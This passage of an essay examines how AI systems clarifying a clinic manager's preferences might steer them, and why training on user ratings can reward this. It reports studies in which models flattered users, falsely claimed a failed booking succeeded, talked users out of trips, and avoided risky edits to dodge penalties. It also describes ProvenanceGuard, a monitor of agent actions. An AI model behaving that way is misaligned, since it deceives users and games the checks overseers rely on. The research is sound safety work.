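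Other experiments that Wu cites come closer. When researchers reversed people's answers to a survey about their own moral views, people noticed only a third to a half of the changes at the time, though that is much more than 9%. The effects may also last, since swapping people's choices between faces influenced their later choices, and reversing their political answers shifted how they intended to vote.

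Wu's result therefore doesn't establish what share of errors a clinic manager would miss, but it does show that a person's acceptance of a summary, or even a fluent defense of it, is weak evidence that the summary is right. A manager who has disliked piped music for years would probably notice if "no piped music" became "soft piped music." A preference for lamps formed ten minutes ago from two pictures would be much easier to swap without the manager noticing. Read-backs are likely to work worst for newly formed preferences, which are also the easiest to steer.

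People can also accept an AI's summary of their opinions without correcting it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals. An AI model then wrote a paragraph for each view, and the researchers asked participants to edit it until it reflected their opinion. Participants edited only 23% of the paragraphs, mostly in minor ways. Many paragraphs may have been accurate, but participants edited fewer than 30% even when the model had seen only a rating from 0 to 100 and had to invent the reasons.

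The effort of correcting errors may be part of the explanation. In the study of company reports, Beck and colleagues found that people marked fewer figures as wrong when they had to supply the right one. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy didn't fall. A bonus for the most accurate people made no difference. People caught 82% of misspelled numbers but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules. A manager may likewise correct "81 seats" to "18" but miss that the summary has changed "calm" to "cozy."

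### The case for changing people's minds

An obvious reply to much of this evidence is that every good design conversation changes what the client wants. Petra's idea of the school changed as Quist drew, and one of Taylor's librarians saw the job as helping inquirers decide what they wanted. A manager who stops wanting armchairs after learning that they take longer to clean has not been harmed. Many people consult an expert for this kind of help, and a system that tried to keep all of the manager's initial opinions unchanged would be a poor adviser.

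The reply is even stronger when the manager had no preference already, because then there was none to preserve. No presentation is perfectly neutral, since something has to come first and every question has some wording. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who survey the public's values should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects." If all such influence were wrong, the systems described earlier that help people form preferences would be pointless.

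Moving toward an AI's opinion is sometimes reasonable. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2025), people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. When an AI gave the opposite answer, people changed theirs 32.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when it agreed. They knew only that the AI had been trained for the task, so giving its answer some weight was sensible. But this AI was biased, and people who worked with it became more biased too.

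The reply shows that change alone isn't a sign of steering, but not that the source of the change is irrelevant. Learning about the cleaning gave the manager a reason that bears on the room, while being shown the lamplit picture first did not. Slovic describes the same difficulty in medicine, drawing on the philosopher Douglas MacLean. If patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to build those preferences and must do so consciously, without dominating the patient. MacLean offers no simple rules for this, but thinks it takes more conversation than doctors usually have with patients.

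### Telling learning from steering

One test is to tell the person how the change came about and ask whether they still endorse it. The explanation has to be specific enough for them to judge. For example, the system could tell the manager, "We showed you five lamplit rooms before the only bare one, and you hadn't mentioned lamps until then," rather than "Our suggestions may have influenced you." If the manager says that the order shouldn't have mattered and asks to look again, the manager doesn't endorse the change.

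This test respects the person's own judgment, but it accepts too many changes. Wu's participants defended choices they had never made. In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose the safer of two bets three times and priced the other one higher three times. Asked whether he was satisfied with his answers, he said, "Yeah." Warnings also failed in the writing experiments, and if an influence persists after it is explained, the person may judge the change using the opinion that the influence produced.

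A second test is whether the change lasts. Simon and colleagues (2008) observe that people often change their preferences while making a decision, so an answer given at the end of a long session may partly reflect the process of deciding. The system could ask again a week later, without showing the earlier answer or the favored picture. If the user no longer wants the lamps, the wish was probably never strong enough to justify spending $400 on them. But people can forget a real preference, and one that somebody else planted can last for years, especially once the clinic has bought the furniture and the staff are used to it. So if a preference lasts, that is a reason to act on it, but poor evidence of where it came from.

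The third test asks whether other fair presentations would have led to the same place. It is the only one that doesn't rely on the person's own account. The experiment proposed earlier, in which managers with equally vague requests see different sets of rooms, would apply it. The results would also give a minimum for how many people the presentation affected. If a share p₁ of one group ends up wanting lamps, and a share p₂ of a similar group that saw the rooms in another order, then

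> share whose choice depended on the order ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

Suppose 70% of managers want lamps when they see the lamplit rooms first and 45% when they see them last. Then, apart from chance differences between the groups, the order determined the choice of at least 25% of the managers. The true share could be higher, because some people may react against whatever they see first and cancel out others in the totals. By the same reasoning, the figures of 45% and 35% in Jakesch and colleagues' survey imply that the favorable assistant changed the answers of at least one person in ten.

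Measuring people's views before the conversation would make the test more informative. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of people discussing opinions with different AI personas, recorded each person's opinion and their confidence in it beforehand. Someone who moves from "no idea" to "lamps" needs different treatment from someone who was sure about ceiling lights and then switched.

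*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) made a similar comparison. Before people discussed policies in groups, some reflected on their views with an AI, some answered fixed prompts and some were in a control group. From start to finish, their opinions moved by an average of 0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points respectively, with no significant differences in the size or direction of the change. With the AI, more of the change seemed to happen before the discussion. The researchers conclude that the AI did not systematically steer people. That is reasonable for the groups as a whole, but the discussion may have erased an earlier influence, and similar averages can hide individuals who moved in opposite directions.

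The hard part of this test is deciding what counts as "fair." A slideshow that leaves out the cost of the lamps might lead to a different choice, but that wouldn't count against the manager's original choice. At a minimum, each version should give the same relevant facts and show each option at its best. People will still disagree about borderline cases, such as whether a photograph of a smiling patient in an armchair is information or advertising.

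Nobody can run a randomized experiment on one manager, but the system can do something similar. Before it writes "lamps" into the specification, it can show the strongest version of the bare room, pictured just as carefully and with the same facts about cost, and ask again. If the manager still chooses lamps, they have kept that preference after seeing at least one fair alternative. If the manager switches, and might switch back after another look at the lamplit room, the two options may be about equally good. In that case, the order of the pictures has done little harm unless somebody profits from one of the answers. The system can tell the manager that the choice is close and suggest borrowing two lamps for a week.

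## Why training can reward steering

A system can start favoring lamps even if nobody profits from them. Training on a score makes high-scoring replies more likely. Suppose the score is how satisfied people are when the conversation ends. A system can raise it by finding out what the clinic manager wants and supplying that, or by leading the manager to want something it can easily supply. If the manager ends up equally pleased, both approaches get the same score, and the second may be easier. Training can reinforce steering even if the system has no plan to manipulate anyone, because it strengthens whatever behavior tends to come before a good score.

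### Which preference to score

Suppose a system has a few stock designs for waiting rooms, all of them lamplit. In a neutral exchange, it asks open questions and shows a wide range of rooms. This leaves the manager's preference as it was, and the final design satisfies that preference 60% of the time. If the system shows only its stock designs, many managers come to like them:

| | Neutral exchange | Only stock designs |
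|---|---|---|
| Design satisfies the original preference | 60% | 30% |
| Design satisfies the preference at the end | 60% | 95% |

Scoring by the final preference favors the stock designs, 95% to 60%, and so rewards steering. Scoring by the original preference favors the neutral exchange, 60% to 30%. With the stock designs, at least 65% of managers are satisfied only because their preference changed, but a satisfaction survey would show only a large improvement.

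One possible remedy is to always score by the original preference, but this can discourage useful teaching. Suppose the manager wants thick curtains to soften the noise and doesn't know that some fabrics resist fire much better than others. The original preference concerns only color, softness and price, and the system can satisfy it 80% of the time if it says nothing about fire. If it explains the risk, the manager chooses a fire-resistant fabric that costs more and comes in fewer colors. That choice satisfies the new preference 90% of the time but the original one only 40%, so scoring by the original preference favors saying nothing.

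Scoring by the final preference favors the explanation here only because 90% is more than 80%. If suitable fabrics were harder to find and the 90% fell to 75%, this score would favor silence too.

The manager seems to have always wanted patients to be safe, so the explanation changed only a belief. This is a good reason to score by people's deeper aims. But somebody has to decide which aims are deeper, and a lamp seller could make the same argument by claiming that the manager had always wanted warmth.

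### A model in which the reward can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a mathematical model of this problem. The usual model of sequential decisions has states of the world, actions, and a fixed reward function that scores what happens. Their dynamic-reward model instead has a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect their judgment. The system's actions can change this state:

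> T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

This is the probability of the next state of the world, s_{t+1}, and the person's next cognitive state, θ_{t+1}, given the current ones and the system's action, a_t. For the clinic, s might be the designs drawn so far, θ might be the manager's current taste, and a might be showing five lamplit rooms. The same action can score differently depending on which θ is used to evaluate it. If no course of action is best by every θ the person could reach, the model has no single right answer until someone chooses which θ to use.

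In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would score this at −100 now, but at +100 once the theories had turned him into a conspiracy theorist. One notion of alignment, real-time reward, scores each step by the person's preference at that moment. By this measure, showing Bob the theories loses 100 at first and gains 100 at each later step, so the total is positive by the third step. Carroll and colleagues say that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time implicitly use real-time reward.

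Final reward scores everything by the preference the person ends up with, so converting Bob earns reward from the first step. The usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward, because people judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

Initial reward protects Bob from being steered toward conspiracy theories if he starts out disliking them. But if he starts out as a believer, the system maximizes initial reward by keeping him one and pulling him back if he begins to have doubts. Initial reward can also encourage change. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. To maximize reward under his initial preference, a system should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though by then he would score every step at −10.

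The other five notions have similar problems:

| Notion | How it scores the system | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | By the preferences the person would have developed without it | Gives no credit for improving on those preferences, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | By current preferences, but it must leave their development unchanged | Rules out teaching, and often everything except doing nothing |
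| Myopic | By the next step only | Can still reward clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | By one preference that someone has designated as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | It must do at least as well as inaction by every preference the person could reach | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD (Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability) also requires choosing an option that no other permitted option beats outright, much as Drexler suggested for comparing designs. If the neutral exchange counts as inaction, ParetoUD rules out the stock designs because they satisfy the original preference less well. If silence counts as inaction in the curtain example, ParetoUD rules out the fire-safety explanation for the same reason.

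The model assumes that the system knows all the relevant preferences and how they change. No real system does, but the assumption makes the result more troubling, because knowing the manager better wouldn't settle which preference to use. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, since people often help one another acceptably without solving this problem.

### Training on user feedback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that led the model to flatter people, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (the tendency to tell people what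 they want to hear even when it is wrong or unwise).

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the new model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it, largely because users in a small trial liked it. User approval had probably helped cause the problem and then helped the model pass its final check. OpenAI made several changes at once, so it is impossible to tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

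OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The dynamic-reward model suggests that this would reduce some kinds of influence and increase others. A longer view discourages clickbait, which earns a click now but reduces trust later. It makes converting Bob more attractive, because the conversion has an early drawback but a lasting benefit. Carroll and colleagues proved that, in a simple case with two possible preferences and an irreversible change, real-time reward favors influence over a long enough period if the person's average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it. A manager who would be content with lamps for ten years is more like Bob than like someone who clicked on a bad headline, so a longer view could also make steering the manager more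 attractive.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a small bias in ratings can grow during training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually involves training a reward model to predict which replies people prefer, and then adjusting the chatbot to score well with it. In the idealized case, the trained chatbot gives reply y to prompt x with probability

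> π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y))

Here π_base is the chatbot before this training, r is the reward, and β is how strongly training favors replies with higher rewards. Suppose the original chatbot agrees with a user's mistaken belief 30% of the time, and agreeing replies get a reward 1 point higher than corrections. After training, the chatbot will agree 54% of the time if β is 1 and 76% of the time if β is 2.

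Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have such a bias by generating 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt in a set where the user was wrong. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the best-scoring reply from a larger sample increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, so optimizing for a reward doesn't always make a model more sycophantic.

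They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person may hold the mistaken belief and see agreement as accuracy. In a clarifying conversation, the person being questioned would usually give the rating. They propose subtracting just enough reward for agreeing with a false belief to return agreement to its original level. In the example above, the penalty would be 1 point. This remedy doesn't apply to most preferences, because a preference such as "I'd like lamps" isn't a false belief.

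Sycophancy also differs from steering, since it supports a view the person already has. But it can change how firmly people hold that view and what they intend to do. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model. On a seven-point scale, those whose model affirmed their actions then rated themselves about one point more in the right than those whose model did not, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship.

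Even so, people rated the affirming model's replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a model on these ratings, but the ratings would have favored the model that shifted people's judgment.

Ratings from ordinary use show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude for those that risked distorting people's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three.

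The ratings seemed to depend on whether people noticed the harm. People who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, while those who showed signs of having acted against their values or made judgments that weren't really their own gave ratings well below average. These low ratings are partly explained by the fact that the researchers often identified such cases from expressions of regret. The ratings also applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated different replies.

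A more carefully designed reward may be safer than raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, using 360 prompts designed to get a chatbot to take over people's judgments. When this model picked the best of up to 32 replies, the share of disempowering replies changed little. This suggests the reward wouldn't make the problem much worse, but wouldn't correct it either.

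The closest evidence of steering itself comes from a simulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained small open models on ratings from simulated users. In one task, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, and it sometimes tried to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

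The researchers then used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lying, but the trained model learned to discourage people from booking. In a different task, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice, and the model learned to recognize them and treat everyone else properly. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change.

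The booking task closely matches the incentive described at the start of this section. The model couldn't supply what the user wanted, so it could get a better rating by making the user want it less. But language models simulated the users, so the experiment doesn't show that real travelers would have changed their minds.

### Rewards for systems that ask questions

Training has already distorted how one deployed system asks questions. The makers of the coding tool Cursor trained its agent, Composer, on users' responses and could release a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. When the team noticed that Composer was making fewer edits, they changed the reward.

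Composer was avoiding a penalty, and nothing suggests that it changed what programmers wanted. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating easier to catch, because people trying to get work done are less forgiving than a benchmark. That is plausible for missing or broken code but less so for steering, because one of their measures of success is how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up, and users who have come to want what they received have no reason to send one.

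None of these experiments trained a system to clarify people's goals and then measured whether the system changed those goals. The risks described below for each reward are therefore inferred.

Satisfaction ratings collected at the end of a conversation carry the clearest risk of rewarding steering, because users rate the result by the preferences they hold at that point, which the system may have changed. Asking for the rating a month later would catch some regrets, though not all.

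Rewarding a system for each intent it discovers, as DiscoverLLM does, could also reward it for intents it created. Rewards for predicting the user have a similar weakness, because a system could earn them by changing the user. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) rewarded an AI tutor and an AI fitness adviser whenever a turn improved their guess about the simulated user's type, such as how a student preferred to learn. The user's type couldn't change during the conversation, so the systems could earn this reward only by learning about the user.

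A real person's preference can change, so a system can also make its guesses more accurate by making people more predictable. Suppose half of managers would prefer lamps. The system might identify a manager's preference 80% of the time by asking good questions. If it instead showed managers a gallery of lamplit rooms that led 95% of them to want lamps, it could guess lamps every time and be right 95% of the time without asking anything.

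Wan and colleagues cite a theorem that adding an improvement bonus of this form doesn't change which behavior is best overall. That offers some protection, but training may not find the best behavior, and the main reward may already favor steering.

Rewarding short conversations could also encourage steering, because people may agree to a ready-made option sooner than they can work out their own. Suppose the neutral exchange takes eight questions and offering the stock designs takes two. Even if the system scores results by the person's original preference, subtracting a penalty of c for each question gives the neutral exchange 0.6 − 8c and the stock designs 0.3 − 2c. The stock designs score higher once c is above 0.05. Developers who penalize questions to save people's time should check whether the skipped questions would have revealed a different preference.

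### Governing influence instead of minimizing it

Kanwal and Tran argue in *Constructive Alignment* that trying to avoid influence altogether is a mistake. Schools and public health campaigns, for example, change preferences on purpose. They criticize ParetoUD because inaction always passes its test, so it would probably recommend doing nothing in many real situations. They want a system to pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change that person, and they propose five criteria.

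*Inner coherence* means little conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. For example, a manager's new fondness for armchairs shouldn't keep clashing with their commitment to hygiene.

*Reflective endorsement* limits how much the person would object to the whole process when judging it by the preference they have at the end. It has the same weakness as final reward, because steering may have produced that preference.

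*Bounded influence* compares people's preferences under the system with those under a baseline:

> Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π0[θ_t])

Here π is how the system behaves, π0 is the baseline, E gives the expected preference at time t, and d is the distance between the expected preferences under π and π0. This distance must stay below one limit at each step, and its sum over all steps must stay below another. Because the formula compares averages, opposite changes in preferences can cancel out and go undetected.

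*Epistemic integrity* requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind a preference don't increase on average. It permits the explanation about fire but doesn't require it, because the manager's error stays the same without it.

*Empowerment under uncertainty* means keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want. Kanwal and Tran give no exact constraint for it.

Applied to the two examples, the criteria would probably give these results:

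| Criterion | Showing only stock designs | Explaining the fire risk |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Passes, unless lamps conflict with another aim | Passes |
| Reflective endorsement | Passes if the manager likes the result | Passes |
| Bounded influence | Fails if the baseline is a balanced gallery and the limit is strict | Could fail if the baseline is silence |
| Epistemic integrity | Passes if the manager forms no false beliefs | Passes |
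| Empowerment | Fails if the manager is still unsure | Passes |

So the case against the stock designs depends mainly on the baseline and on whether the system realizes that the manager is unsure. *Constructive Alignment* does not settle the baseline, the limits, the distance measure or how to represent the layers of preference. It offers no experiment, and the system is supposed to pursue a person's true well-being, which can't be observed directly. Kanwal and Tran also acknowledge that comparing a system against no intervention is a poor test when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

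For education, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. For the clinic, the comparison would be with a competent designer, who would mention the fire risk and show more than one style of room. With that baseline, the explanation would no longer count as excessive influence, but the one-sided gallery still could. However, many designers have a house style and steer clients toward it, so someone would still have to decide which designers to use as the standard.

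## Checking the specification with the person

The specification for the waiting room has eleven lines, and the clinic is about to spend up to $6,000 based on it. The system may have misread the manager on some lines. Others may match exactly what the manager said but rest on a factual mistake, or on a preference the manager formed from a one-sided set of pictures. Several checks can find such errors before the clinic orders anything, though most of them take the manager's time.

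### Reading the goal back

A read-back takes the manager a minute or two and catches obvious misreadings, such as a budget of $60,000. It is much worse at catching omissions, because the manager is reacting only to what is there.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, includes an example in which a user asks an assistant to book everything for a business trip to London (OpenAI, 2025). The assistant first lists its plans and asks whether they sound right. It labels non-stop flights as an assumption, but it also lists a total budget of $4,000 without a label, even though the request doesn't mention a budget. A user in a hurry could approve that figure without noticing where it came from.

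The more often people approve mistakes, the less their approval shows that a specification is correct. Suppose one line in ten is wrong and the manager approves 98% of the correct ones. If the manager catches 80% of the wrong lines, an approved line has a 2% chance of being wrong. In Wu's experiment with secretly swapped choices, people objected to 9% of the swaps. If the manager caught wrong lines at that rate, an approved line would have a 9% chance of being wrong, barely below the 10% chance it had before the manager checked it.

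The manager would probably do better than that on long-held preferences, and the system can make it harder to approve the specification without thinking. It can state consequences ("You will have four fewer seats than now"), or leave the number of seats blank for the manager to fill in. It should also save read-backs for things that matter. OpenAI warns that repeatedly asking people to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve every request automatically. For the clinic, one read-back that focuses on the six inferred and assumed lines is better than eleven separate requests for approval.

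Wu's experiment and the study in which British adults left most AI-written paragraphs unedited did not test reading a specification back to the person, so neither gives a failure rate for specifications.

### Trying out particular cases

The manager may easily approve "lamps replace the ceiling lights during opening hours" but may not have thought of a consequence that is harder to approve: an 80-year-old patient filling in a form at five o'clock in December with the only lamp behind her.

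Programmers have a well-developed version of this check. *TiCoder*, a method for writing code with a language model, first appeared in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022). It works roughly like this:

1. The user describes a program, and the model writes several candidate programs and several tests. Each test pairs an input with the output it should produce.
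2. TiCoder runs the candidates on the tests and looks for inputs on which they disagree.
3. It shows the user one of these tests and asks whether the output is right.
4. It drops the candidates that conflict with the answer, then picks another test.

Suppose the user wants the elements that two lists share. Given the lists [2, 2, 3] and [2, 2, 5], some candidate programs return [2] and others return [2, 2]. If the user rejects [2, 2], the system discards every program that keeps duplicates. The user has decided how to handle duplicates without having to think of the question or read any code.

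The user can also answer "undefined," meaning the program should never receive such an input. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) describes a variant in which a user who rejects a test can supply the correct output. This gives the system more information but requires more effort from the user. Beck and colleagues found that people flagged fewer errors when they had to correct them.

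TiCoder needs few questions. On two standard collections of short programming problems, the first test shown matched the intended behavior 61% and 73% of the time. Within ten tests, it found a matching one for 87% and 96% of the problems, after an average of 1.7 and 1.5 questions. These problems have known solutions, so the figures assume that whoever answers knows what the program should do.

In a controlled study of 15 professional developers, which Lahiri summarizes, participants judged AI-written code correctly about twice as often with TiCoder as without it. They also reported less mental effort, and most preferred working this way. Afterward, they could rerun the approved tests whenever the code changed. Because the study was small and used benchmark problems, it supports using the check to catch misreadings but doesn't show that cases help someone who has no view yet.

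Newer work has not settled how many cases it is best to check with the person. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, recommends asking people where the expected behavior is ambiguous and keeping their answers with the tests. It also calls for a comparison between asking a few targeted questions and having a developer approve every test, since asking a few questions interrupts people less but may leave more errors.

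For the clinic, the system could draw several rooms that all satisfy the eleven lines and ask the manager about situations where the results would differ from room to room. Each case might take the manager half a minute. The main weakness is that the system finds these cases by comparing the rooms, so a flaw they all share will not show up. Cases can also sway the manager, because a vivid story about one elderly patient may count for more than a dull fact about forty others.

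### Tracing each action to its source

The system can run another check without taking any of the manager's time, unless it finds a problem. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a program called ProvenanceGuard that examines each action an agent proposes. It blocks the action if nothing in the user's request, the descriptions of the available tools or the record of earlier steps supports it. It ignores actions that only look something up. For the rest, it applies three tests in order:

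1. The kind of action must fit the task. If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, the agent may not send Daniel money.
2. Every value that should come from the context must be derivable from it. A payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months of rent at $850 a month. A payment of $300 fails if the user said $30.
3. The context must leave only one reasonable action. If the user says to "handle" some payment requests, the agent might pay them, decline them or ask what to do, so it may not simply pay.

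An action that meets the first two conditions is called admissible. The third test can then be written as

> allow x only if x is admissible and no different action x′ is admissible

Taken literally, this rule would block an order for lamps whenever two shops sold suitable ones. But it is a good rule when the choice is between paying a bill and refusing to pay it.

For the third test, a language model looks for admissible actions without seeing the agent's proposed action. She and colleagues hide that action so that the model won't simply find reasons for the agent's choice. People shown a summary of "what you want" are prone to the same mistake, which is another reason to have the manager fill in the number of seats before seeing the system's figure.

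The researchers compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt asking a model whether the action was misaligned. They used recorded runs from two benchmarks, one made up of requests with missing information and the other of workplace tasks. The figures are averages over 11 models:

| | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, incomplete requests | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, workplace tasks | 32.4% | 18.7% |
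| Aligned runs interrupted, incomplete requests | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, workplace tasks | 31.2% | 13.0% |

Much of the improvement came simply from asking for evidence. A single prompt telling the model to look for provenance missed 14.7% of misaligned runs on incomplete requests and 20.9% on workplace tasks. But it also interrupted 36.8% of successful workplace runs, so on those tasks, splitting the check into stages helped mainly by avoiding needless interruptions.

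The gains were less consistent for strong models. On workplace tasks, GPT-5 missed 7.4% of misaligned runs with ProvenanceGuard and only 2.3% with the single prompt. But with the single prompt it also interrupted 45.2% of successful runs, compared with 13.2% with ProvenanceGuard, and these frequent interruptions probably help explain the lower miss rate.

The third row of the table is based on only 34 aligned runs, which She and colleagues acknowledge is too few to show whether needless interruptions increased. Misaligned runs were also unusually common in that set, at 148 of 182. At the same rates, if only one action in ten were wrong, ProvenanceGuard would stop about 23 of every 100 actions, 13 of them unnecessarily. That could lead people to approve actions automatically, as OpenAI warns. No users took part in these tests, so they don't show how well people would respond to the interruptions.

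The check cost an average of 1.1 cents per case on four commercial models, compared with 0.3 cents for the single prompt. It took 2.9 seconds with one fast model and 7.5 seconds with a small model that the researchers ran on their own computer.

Suppose the clinic's system tries to order 18 chairs, all with arms. It can trace the number to the layout the manager chose, but the specification marks the arms as assumed, so the order does not go through. The system can then ask only about the arms.

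An order for lamps would pass, because the manager did pick the lamplit picture. ProvenanceGuard only traces a value back to the conversation, so it can't detect that the system had shown five lamplit rooms first. It also compares each action with the agent's own plan, so an action can pass if it fits a plan that was wrong from the start. It doesn't check text that the agent writes, such as the letter telling patients about the new room.

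### Asking again

People with a settled preference should give the same answer a week later, when the question is worded differently, and when the options are in a different order. Each change tests something different.

Suppose 60 of 100 managers have a settled preference between the lamplit room and the bare one, and the other 40 pick whichever picture comes first. Showing the pictures again in the same order would produce the same 100 answers, so every preference would look settled. Reversing the order would make all 40 switch. If the 40 were picking at random instead, about 20 of them would give the same answer twice by chance, so about a quarter of the 80 consistent answers would not reflect a real preference.

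Rewording a question can show that the answer depended on the question's form. The manager gave up four seats and another $3,000 for privacy at the desk. If the manager later says this privacy is worth at most $1,000, the system should show both answers and ask what explains the difference. Averaging them would be pointless, since the midpoint is no more likely than either answer to be what the manager wants.

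This check is most useful for preferences that formed during the conversation. It doesn't catch a mistaken belief, which the manager will repeat however the question is worded, or a preference that the system created and the manager has since adopted. The manager may also remember the first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Asking again also delays the work, so the system should do it only for choices that would be hard to undo.

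The experiments on preference reversals did not test whether people get better specifications when a system asks them twice, so this use of repeated questions is still a proposal.

### A second proposal

The clinic could also give the manager's request and answers to a second AI system and have it write its own specification without seeing the first. The manager would then look only at the lines that differ. If one specification replaces the ceiling lights with lamps and the other uses both, at least one system has gone beyond what the manager said.

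This is a good way to find assumptions that one system made without stating them. It works less well when both systems overlook the same things, as may happen with Buddy's simulated users. Using a different model doesn't rule this out, since every agent in SLR-Eval missed the same third or so of the experts' objections.

The second system could also be the one to present the strongest version of the bare room before the manager settles on lamps. This is the most direct of these checks on steering, but the manager may simply follow whichever system argued last or wrote better. Reversing the order for some managers would show how common that was.

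The manager has to read more, though perhaps only three lines out of eleven. None of the work described here tested whether people make better choices this way. There is also evidence that models tend to offer similar ideas, which is a reason to expect less variety from a second system than from a second designer.

### Keeping early choices reversible

Some errors will get past every check, so it helps to do the work in an order that allows for later changes. OpenAI tells its models to prefer actions that are easy to reverse, to make backups before steps that are hard to reverse, and to try a dry run where possible. In one of its examples, a user wants old promotional emails deleted. The assistant offers to archive them instead, and to show the user a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

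The same approach is possible in a waiting room. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the new position for the desk is wrong. Moving the desk costs $1,500, and moving it back costs the same. Testing the position with a folding table for a week costs $200 and would reveal three in four such mistakes. The test saves an expected 0.2 × 0.75 × $3,000 = $450, which is $250 more than it costs. It would be worth doing for any chance of error above about 9%.

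Even when a trial can be reversed, somebody has to notice that it is going badly, and a week may be too short to reveal problems that appear only in flu season. Reversibility is also a weak defense against steering, because a week with the lamps may itself make the manager fond of them.

### What developers tell their models

These checks help little if the system doesn't know when to use them. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to respond to unclear requests with a robust answer or a safe guess, stating assumptions and asking questions as appropriate. By default, the models were to assume that users have roughly the goals of an average, reasonable person, and to avoid trivial questions. Under that default, the system wouldn't ask the manager about screws, but the default doesn't help with lamps because reasonable people differ about them.

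The rules are stricter for agents. An agent and its user should agree on which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or change, and when it must stop and ask. If the agent can't finish within those limits, it has to request wider ones, even when it believes exceeding them would serve the user.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganized version of the spec on October 29, 2026, based on five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI says it made the change because more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

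Greater freedom to interpret intent makes it easier for a model to act on its own conclusion about what the user "really" wants, and the new text is meant to prevent this. Under that text, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model may point out that someone could regret sending an angry email and help them think again, but it must not treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made. In the clinic, a system that predicts the manager will eventually choose lamps may say so and show pictures, but it may not write "lamps" into the specification on that basis.

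*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on memories and earlier conversations. Under this section, models should distinguish what a user has told them from what they have inferred, and they shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference. An inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher standing. When something is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. For instance, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details change.

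These rules cover several of the misreadings described earlier, including the profile note that led models to leave out warnings. But they describe intended behavior, and *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. OpenAI has also moved its guidance on side effects to a level that users can override. That seems reasonable for a manager who wants fewer interruptions, but it removes a safeguard for someone who doesn't realize what they are waiving.

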